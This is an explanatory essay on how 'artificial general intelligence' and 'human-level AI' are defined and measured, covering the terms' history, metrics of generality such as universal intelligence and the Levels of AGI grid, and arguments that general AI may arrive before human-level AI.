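# Generality and human-level capability: whether AGI comes before human-level AI, and what counts as learning from scratch

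## What do "general", "human-level" and "from scratch" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence covers a wide range of problems instead of one. Human-level AI means a machine that does as well as people. These seem to be different properties, though many writers treat them as a single milestone. A pocket calculator divides long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can only do arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that write by predicting one word after another, did many things poorly. They contradicted themselves within a page and got short sums wrong, yet the same program would attempt a poem, a translation or a recipe. The science journalist George Musser drew this contrast in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describing calculators as superhuman but narrow and the first language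 models as general though "barely articulate".

Generality is the range of problems a system can handle or learn to handle, regardless of how well it does on each. Capability level is how well it performs on a given problem, usually compared with people. A calculator has a very high capability level at arithmetic but almost no generality. Early language models were fairly general, but their capability level was low.

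Generality in this sense belongs to a program, not the hardware. Any ordinary computer is already universal in Alan Turing's sense, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any other computing machine. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, made this point near the start of his Stanford lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). But somebody has to write each of those programs, whereas AGI researchers hope to build one system that covers the range of tasks by itself.

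### Where the terms come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where he argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between rival powers. He needed a name for AI that could run an arms industry without people. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind almost anywhere in industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. The definition therefore included a comparison with people from the beginning, but Gubrud did not expect machines to stop at human level, or even to match it exactly along the way. He thought real systems would develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human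 equivalence".

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI" and that he asked friends for something less provocative. Narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task, is after all real AI in its own way, as he conceded in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

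The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term, partly because philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds, and partly because its opposite is "weak AI". "Weak" is a poor description of Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but Deep Blue was the kind of project that "AGI" was a reaction against. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as games, and adopted "AGI" to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that made everyone else's work look frivolous. She adds that many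 of the narrow projects later helped work on general AI.

Goertzel wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, telling Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems call for different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This is a good argument against a single faculty that does everything, but a much weaker one against the claim, which Goertzel kept, that one system can be more general than another. A person can learn far more kinds of thing than a chess program can, and "general" need not mean more than that. Goertzel also formally defined generality of intelligence separately from degree of intelligence.

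"Human-level AI" comes from an older tradition whose central figure is John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy (1998) complained that slow progress and the demand for useful products had led many people to redefine AI in ways that "preclude human-level AI", by leaving to humans the parts of a task that a program ought to do. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gave the field's ultimate aim as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. He knew that progress towards this aim was uneven, since some programs of his day had abilities that children develop only in their teens but lacked others that every two-year-old has. He also warned against applying human intelligence tests to machines. A child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks, but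 the same feat is trivial for a computer and doesn't predict what else it can do.

In a 2005 paper, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress along the way. His sample, taken from an American job exchange, includes computer programmers, paralegals and geographers, as well as dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Machines need only be able to automate the jobs, however, because many of today's jobs will vanish for other reasons, as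 making buggy whips did.

"Human-level" is a vague term until someone specifies which tasks count and which people are the comparison. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests making Nilsson's test concrete with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, but admits that this is a bit unfair because probably no single person could pass every exam. An unusually skilled person might pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training for it. A machine that passed all of them would therefore match trained workers in each job and be far more capable than any individual.

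By then the two vocabularies had merged. MIRI describes "human-level AI" as Nilsson's name for what it calls AGI, and the Foresight Institute equated the two. The definition with the most money behind it came from OpenAI, whose charter of April 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by economic performance. It sets a level (better than humans) and an extent (most valuable work), but doesn't specify whether the system can learn anything further. OpenAI has not used this definition consistently. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* glossed the term as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeated the mission of making AGI benefit humanity without defining AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when Nvidia's chief executive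 and OpenAI's president each said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition or a test.

### Three things people mean by AGI

One meaning of "general" is that the machine can already do something useful with a very wide range of requests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds a strong form of this view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, and in 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in an essay that AGI had arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, a system can give mediocre answers and still be AGI.

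Another meaning is matching people at everything, so that a single bad gap is enough to fail. Legg, who suggested the word "general", now defines his terms largely this way. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and his "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories. He would accept that a system qualified if it passed a large suite of typical human tasks and if teams of people, given months to search and full access to its workings, could find no weak point. Legg's list leaves out dishwashing and roofing, which Nilsson's includes, so a machine could be human-level by Legg's list and fail Nilsson's badly. Mitchell thinks that once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry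 and doorknobs, the field narrowed its definitions of AGI to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

The remaining meaning is the ability to learn new things, including things the system's makers never had in mind. On this view, a system's present skill is only weak evidence of that ability. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better.

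A system could qualify as AGI by breadth and performance but not by learning. MIRI's *What is AGI?* describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that bundles many of the best narrow programs into one system. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, which MIRI says is also a fair description of most individual people. Suppose engineers then extended the bundle until it held a program for every job on Nilsson's list, each as good as a trained worker. It would have great breadth and pass the employment test, and if it ran without supervision it would presumably meet OpenAI's definition too. But if a new occupation appeared, the bundle would have no program for it and no way of making one. The engineers would have to add one, whereas a human recruit would learn the work in a few months.

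The example is somewhat artificial, because most jobs involve some learning. A paralegal who could not learn a new statute would soon be useless, so a bundle that matched people at every job would need at least the ability to learn within each one. It could still be unable to learn jobs outside the list. Nilsson saw little point in thousands of special-purpose programs and wanted educable systems that people could teach to do any job. That is close to the "child machine", a proposal dating to the 1940s by McCarthy's account, for a machine that would improve by reading and by experience. A child machine would fail the employment test completely when first switched on, but it might still be more general than the bundle.

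From here on, "AGI" means a machine with high generality, except in discussions of a writer's own definition. Generality includes both what the machine can already do and what it can learn to do. "Human-level AI" means a machine that is at least as good as people at every task on some stated list.

### How a language model comes by its competence

Bach's complaint about reading the internet concerns how present systems acquire their skills. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which normally start out random. Training changes them in tiny steps so that the output improves by some measure. The weights hold what the network has learned, so anyone who copies them also copies the skill.

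Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The network receives a stretch of text, most of it written by people, and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be fragments of words.) If it gave the actual next word a probability $p$, its penalty is $-\log p$, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower this penalty, across an enormous body of text. A network that has picked up some geography will do better at finishing the sentence "The capital of Peru is", even though nobody sets out to teach it geography. This is why Agüera y Arcas thinks next-word prediction is unlike other narrow tasks such as chess.

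In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score as its reward, and the training procedure changes the system's weights so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. This requires only a way of scoring attempts, not the right answers. A chess program can get one point for a win and none for a loss, and a language model can get a point for each correct solution to a mathematics problem. Developers often apply reinforcement learning to a model after pretraining, in which case the trial and error starts from what the model has learned from human text.

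In-context learning does not change the model's weights. For example, a user can describe the rules of an invented card game, perhaps with two or three sample hands, and the model can play it even though the game appeared nowhere in its training. The rules and sample hands are part of the session's text, which the network takes as input each time it produces a word. The next session starts without them unless other software has saved a record and feeds it back in.

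"Learning from scratch" means learning without some kind of prior, which is anything a learner has before its experience begins. People differ on which priors they exclude. A network that starts from random weights and learns a board game by playing against itself has seen no human games, but its programmers gave it the rules. A language model facing the invented card game has no knowledge of that task, but its weights were shaped by a vast amount of human writing. A newborn child has read nothing, but its brain is the product of a very long period of evolution. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a definition of intelligence around this problem, scoring a learner by the skill it gains relative to its priors and experience. Anyone using the phrase therefore needs to specify what the learner starts without, such as human data, trained weights or knowledge of the task.

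The argument about AGI and human-level AI now depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can measure breadth separately from level, or whether every test of one also measures the other. If the two can be separated, the second is whether a machine could be general while people still outperformed it at many things, and for how long. The third, on which Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree, is whether getting its competence from humans affects a machine's generality.

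## How can generality be measured separately from performance?

Suppose three AI systems take the same five tests, on each of which the typical person gets 100. System A is a brilliant specialist that gets 300 on one test and nothing on the rest. System B gets 40 on everything. System C gets 250, 180, 120, 90 and 30. There are several simple ways to turn these scores into a ranking by generality:

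| System | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Tests above 25 | Tests at 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 250, 180, 120, 90, 30 | 134 | 30 | 5 | 3 |

C has the highest mean and the most tests at 100 or more. B has the highest minimum score, and B and C tie on the number of tests above 25. A doesn't come first under any of the rules, but it ranks above B on both the mean and the number of tests at 100 or more. That is strange for a measure of breadth, since A can do only one thing and B can do a little of everything. Neither B nor C is human-level on this list, because B scores below the typical person on every test and C does so on two.

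The threshold matters as much as the rule. If the passing score is 35 instead of 25, B passes five tests and C passes four. At 50, B passes none and C still passes four. Counting how many things a system can do therefore requires first deciding how well it has to do them.

The mean also depends on the choice of tests. Suppose A does well only on the chess test, and the tester splits that test into openings, middlegames and endgames, with A scoring 300 on each. There are now seven tests instead of five, and A's mean rises from 60 to about 129, although A has learned nothing new.

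### A single score over every possible environment

One way to avoid choosing a list of tests is to include every possible test. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which informally describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and it also sends the agent a reward, a number for how well things are going. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

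Their formal definition adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. $E$ is the set of all environments that have capped rewards and can be described by a computer program. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

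The sum needs weights because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligence test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, knowingly or not. Giving simpler environments more weight rewards agents that also prefer simple explanations.

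Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence rewards breadth. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. The learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play terrible chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because a huge number of environments contain some regularity simple enough for it to exploit.

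However, $\Upsilon$ combines breadth and level in one number, and they can't be separated from the score alone. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits (real ones would need far longer programs). Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to 0.875. An agent that is mediocre everywhere, earning 0.5 in each environment, scores $0.5 \times 0.875 = 0.4375$. An agent that is good only in the simplest environment, earning 0.875 there and nothing in the other two, gets the same score, $0.875 \times 0.5 = 0.4375$.

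Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly either, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes a practical test hard to build. Any real test would have to use a finite sample of environments. The complexities also depend somewhat on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but even ten bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

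*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Different weights could produce a different ranking. $\Upsilon$ also provides no usable mark for "human-level", because it is unclear where people would rank. Legg and Hutter suspected that human universal intelligence might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

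### Success plotted against difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure breadth and level with separate numbers. They start from a problem with comparing scores across tasks, as the five-test table does. In their example, two agents attempt the same 24 questions, grouped into six tasks, and get the same average. The first agent looks more general because it gets something right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But when the questions are sorted by difficulty, the second is reliable on easy questions and fails mostly on hard ones, while the first always fails one kind of question, including the easy examples. They therefore consider the second agent more general.

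For them, an agent is fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty. They plot a curve $\psi(h)$, the proportion of questions of difficulty $h$ that the agent gets right, and calculate:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

The area under the curve, $\Psi$, is the paper's measure of capability. $M$ gives more weight to successes on harder questions. $S$ is the spread, and generality is $1/S$. If an agent gets everything right up to difficulty $\Psi$ and nothing beyond it, then $M = \Psi^2/2$, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Failing easy questions while passing harder ones increases the spread and lowers generality.

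Suppose a test covers two subjects at difficulties from 0 to 10, with equally many questions on each subject at every difficulty.

| System | What it solves | Capability $\Psi$ | Spread $S$ | Generality $1/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 0 | Infinite |
| Weak generalist | Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Specialist | One subject up to difficulty 8, nothing in the other | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
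| Eccentric | Nothing below difficulty 6, everything from 6 to 10 | 4 | 6.93 | 0.14 |

The specialist gets half of all questions right up to difficulty 8, so its capability is $0.5 \times 8 = 4$. Its $M$ is $0.5 \times 32 = 16$, which makes its spread $\sqrt{32 - 16} = 4$. It is as capable as the generalist but much less general. The weak generalist is half as capable as the specialist but as general as any system can be.

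On this definition, a machine can be both general and weak. Generality is very easy to achieve at the bottom of the capability scale. A program that answered all of the most trivial questions and no others would also have infinite generality, so a generality score means little unless one reports capability with it.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and generality don't always go together in practice. In one study, 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters or filled in gaps. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic patterns, were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series with such patterns but failed easy ones of other kinds. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability and a rescaled version of generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In an object-recognition study that compared humans, monkeys and neural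 networks, the correlation was 0.92, though the researchers suspect that the narrow range of difficulties may have produced it.

Most of these experiments involved a single kind of task, such as mazes, so they did not measure generality across very different tasks. Measuring that would require one scale of difficulty for all the tasks, and the choice of scale can change the result. The researchers analysed 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into species, using two measures of difficulty on the same programs and flowers. More capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32) when a flower's difficulty depended on how many of the most similar flowers belonged to other species. The correlation was +0.11 when difficulty depended on how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

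A big problem in measuring the generality of AI is that the result depends on whether task difficulty is based on what people or machines find hard. Long division is hard for people and trivial for computers, while folding laundry is the reverse. A machine that divides perfectly but cannot fold a shirt fails an easy task by human standards, but it may look quite general if difficulty is based on what machines find hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, based on the resources a task requires, but they don't have one yet.

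### The Levels of AGI grid

"Levels of AGI" (also titled *Position*), a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, rates performance and generality separately on a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults.

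The table has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Deep Blue is Exceptional but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" and left every higher general level empty. They defined generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Like counting the tests on which a system scores above 25 or above 100, this definition depends on a threshold, so a system's generality will usually fall as the target rises.

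Morris and colleagues did not decide which tasks belong on the list or how many a system must pass, though they expected the share to be "a very high percentage" and probably not all. Suppose a score of 100 in the five-test example stands for the median skilled adult. C would then be Competent or better on three of the five tests, which is probably too few for Competent AGI. B would not be Competent on any test, and could be Emerging AGI only if an unskilled person would also score about 40.

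Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality to replace the two columns. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, the DeepMind levels depend on the minimum performance a system reaches across tasks, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Their measure is closer to what most people mean by breadth, and it allows for systems that can do twenty kinds of task but not two hundred. But it still requires a decision about how well an agent must do a task to have "mastered" it.

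Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks required in the general column of their grid, because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use in advance. A bundle of narrow programs that covered every existing job but could not learn a new one would therefore fail one of their requirements. They published no benchmark, but wanted testers to keep adding new tasks because nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do.

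### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. The list excludes physical skills.

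Each ability has smaller parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. To get the adaptation point, a system has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its attempts. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points, losing the adaptation point and half of those for induction. Graders have no fixed set of questions. They can use any available tests and judge for themselves whether a system has the ability, so two graders may disagree.

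| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

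Because no ability can earn more than ten points, a system gets no extra credit for being superhuman at something. In the five-test example, capping each test at 100 would give means of 20 for A, 40 for B and 84 for C, so the specialist would no longer outrank B. But the total still mixes breadth with level. A system with five points on every ability would get 50%, and so would one with full marks on five abilities and zero on the other five.

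Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total. They also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a huge amount of text in each session. This works for some jobs, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience.

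Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wanted a total that would penalise such gaps. He used a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. Lower values of $p$ give the worst scores more influence, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, the average approaches the lowest score. Fourati averaged the results for $p$ between −1 and 1, which gave GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He used a slightly earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.) His approach exposes the gaps, but the exact figures are rather arbitrary. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati's figure for GPT-5 at that point is 16% only because he replaced its zero with one millionth. If he had used one thousandth, it would have been about 31%.

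A more basic objection is that a test made for people may not measure the same ability in a machine, which psychologists call a problem of construct validity. McCarthy's warning about digit-repeating tests applies here, since the working-memory score includes repeating and rearranging short lists. GPT-4 earned full marks on the text version of this task but zero for on-the-spot reasoning. The speed score includes simple arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can do instantly. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that many psychological tests might not be valid for computing systems, and said researchers should check them first.

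Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many specific abilities separately, so that a system cannot easily use one to cover for another. They advise graders to reword questions in case a model has seen them in training, and they treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability. These measures protect against memorised answers and lucky shortcuts. They don't show that the ten human abilities are the right categories for a machine's abilities, or that a machine with full marks on all ten could do the other things that people with those marks can do. There is a great deal of evidence for that inference in people, but it may not apply to machines.

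*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that breadth here means coverage of different domains, not success under new conditions. A system could cover all ten domains and still fail when circumstances changed.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, propose a more careful version of the same approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They also use ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition, but they would test each with several kinds of private task and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system would get a profile showing the percentage of those people it beats on each ability. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each ability, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

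The profile still has the problem of construct validity, which Burnell and colleagues list as a source of uncertainty. They also test the whole system, including its tools and its harness (the software that feeds the model tasks and carries out its actions), so the same model could get a better profile with a better harness.

### The g-factor is not generality

Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in a different sense for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he explained this by a single underlying factor, *g*. Statisticians now estimate *g* by finding the combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40% to 60%. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number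 of abilities.

Suppose three programs take three tests, and one scores 10 on every test, another 20 and the third 30. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor accounts for all the variation. If we add a hundred tests on which all three programs score zero, the programs look much narrower, but the factor still accounts for all the variation because the new tests add none. A test on which everyone gets full marks adds none either. People who design intelligence tests usually leave out both kinds of question because they don't help distinguish one person from another, even though the answers would show a lot about what people can and cannot do.

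A strong *g* therefore describes a population, which can still include a few extreme specialists. A person's own score on the factor measures how well they do compared with others, which is closer to capability level than to generality. In their maze study, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that some individuals were very general by their measure, even though the population had no strong *g*. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation.

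Krakauer applied the method to language models and found that one factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, much more than in people. Krakauer acknowledges that scores would correlate even without a shared faculty of general intelligence, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything and most train on overlapping text. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that specialised in reasoning appeared. The later group had only four models, so the drop may not mean much. Even a real drop wouldn't show that any model became less general, because the factor's share could fall while every model learned to do more, as long as they improved in different ways.

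### What the measures can settle about the order

Some of these definitions determine, without any testing, whether AGI comes before human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities. AGI then can't come before human-level AI on that list, because the two are the same thing. In the grid from Morris and colleagues, a system can count as general at the level of an unskilled person, so some form of AGI will come first unless a system jumps straight to a higher level. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about the order even if they agree about what every existing machine can do.

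The measure from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues doesn't assume that either generality or human-level capability comes first, so in principle it could provide evidence about the order. Researchers would look for a system that, on the same questions, was at least as general as people but less capable. They would first need an acceptable scale of difficulty across the whole range of human tasks. Until then, a profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose is more practical. It can show whether a low overall result comes from a few large gaps or from weakness everywhere, and whether a system matches a named group of people on a named list. It cannot show what the system can do outside that list.

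Learning is the hardest part to measure. On most ordinary tests, a system that has already practised every task can get the same score as one that could have learned them all quickly. The universal intelligence measure depends on learning, since an agent must find out how each new environment works, but nobody can calculate its score. Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten abilities, but say that good tests of it are still missing. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency is a more direct attempt to measure it.

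## Why might general intelligence come before human-level AI?

The simplest reason to expect AGI before human-level AI is that a human-level machine must match people at every ability, while a machine with high generality only has to be of some use across the whole range. A machine that matches people at nineteen of the twenty abilities on a list is not human-level on that list, however good it is at the nineteen. Several other arguments support the same conclusion, though some are much weaker than others.

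### The slowest ability sets the date

Suppose twenty abilities are independent, and each has a 90% chance of reaching human level by some future year. The chance that all twenty will have done so is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Now suppose each has a 99% chance of reaching a lower level, such as that of a slow beginner, by the same year. The chance that all twenty will have done so is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. In that year, a machine that is passable at everything is likely and a human-level one is unlikely, even though each ability taken alone has probably reached human level.

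The same thing happens with dates. Suppose each ability reaches human level at a random moment in the next 20 years. About half will reach it by year 10, but the last will take about 19 years on average.

Longer lists of abilities widen the gap. With a hundred abilities, the chance of reaching human level on all of them falls to about 1 in 38,000, while the chance of clearing the lower bar on all of them is still 37%. This result is somewhat suspect, because anyone can lengthen a list by splitting each ability into five, which doesn't change what any machine can do. The calculation goes wrong because the pieces aren't independent. For example, a program that has mastered chess openings has probably mastered endgames too.

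Whole abilities are linked as well, since one better training method can improve many of them at once. Suppose there is an even chance that a single common cause decides the fate of all twenty abilities together, and an even chance that they develop independently. The results are then halfway between the two extremes:

| How the twenty abilities develop | All at human level | All above the lower bar |
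|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 82% |
| Even chance of moving together | 51% | 90% |
| Always together | 90% | 99% |

Krakauer found that a single factor accounts for most of the variation in language models' scores, which suggests that written skills, at least, tend to improve together. Writing and roofing are probably much less closely linked, so the argument is stronger for a list like Nilsson's, which includes dishwashers and roofers' helpers, than for a list of desk tasks.

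Correlation between abilities narrows the gap but can't reverse the order, because a machine that clears the higher bar on every ability also clears the lower one. The order is guaranteed only because the example treats AGI as a lower bar on the same list of abilities. The example also assumes that the lower bar is easy to clear on every ability. If a machine has a 99% chance of clearing it on each of nineteen abilities but only a 30% chance on the twentieth, its chance of clearing it on all twenty drops to 25%.

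Another way to relax the standard is to allow a few failures, as the definition from Morris and colleagues does. The chance that at least eighteen of the twenty independent abilities have reached human level is 68%, compared with 12% for all twenty.

### Abilities that a general mind may not need

We can't work out from the arithmetic which abilities will be slowest to develop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, has given a reason to think that a general intelligence could do without some of the slowest ones.

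His argument starts with natural selection, which built the human brain by adding to older primate brains, without aiming at anything in particular. People therefore have specialised abilities for walking, throwing and guessing what others are thinking, as well as whatever lets them learn calculus or engineering. Humans have both because of how they evolved, but an engineer might be able to build the general learning ability without most of the specialised ones. The result would be an infrahuman general intelligence, a mind that can learn a very wide range of things but is weaker than a human mind overall.

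*Relative ability*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, explains that this idea seems strange because humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees that we have never seen an animal with a weaker version of the same general ability. The page grades machines on a scale from "strictly infrahuman" to "optimal", with chess as its main example. In 1966 a chess program could do nothing that a human master couldn't. By 1986 programs were still weaker than masters but could surprise them with some moves, and by 2006 they always won. General intelligence might also develop through weaker stages.

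This shows that general intelligence below human level is conceivable, but not that anyone can build it. Chess ability comes in degrees, but general intelligence may not, depending partly on whether it is one ability or many. Someone who has been blind or paralysed from birth can still become a physicist, which is some evidence that general thought doesn't require the use of a particular specialism. But that person's brain has the same evolutionary history as everyone else's, and general thought may reuse specialised machinery. For example, people use their sense of space to read graphs and parts of the visual system to read words. A machine without these would need substitutes.

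Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect AI to be slow to acquire the specialisms. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a room, tend to be hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to evolution, which perfected the skills that mattered most for survival, so walking feels simple to us.

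*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a passage in which Moravec pictures human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. If he was right, a machine could have a huge range of abilities before it matched humans at the ones on the peaks, and it wouldn't be human-level until it did.

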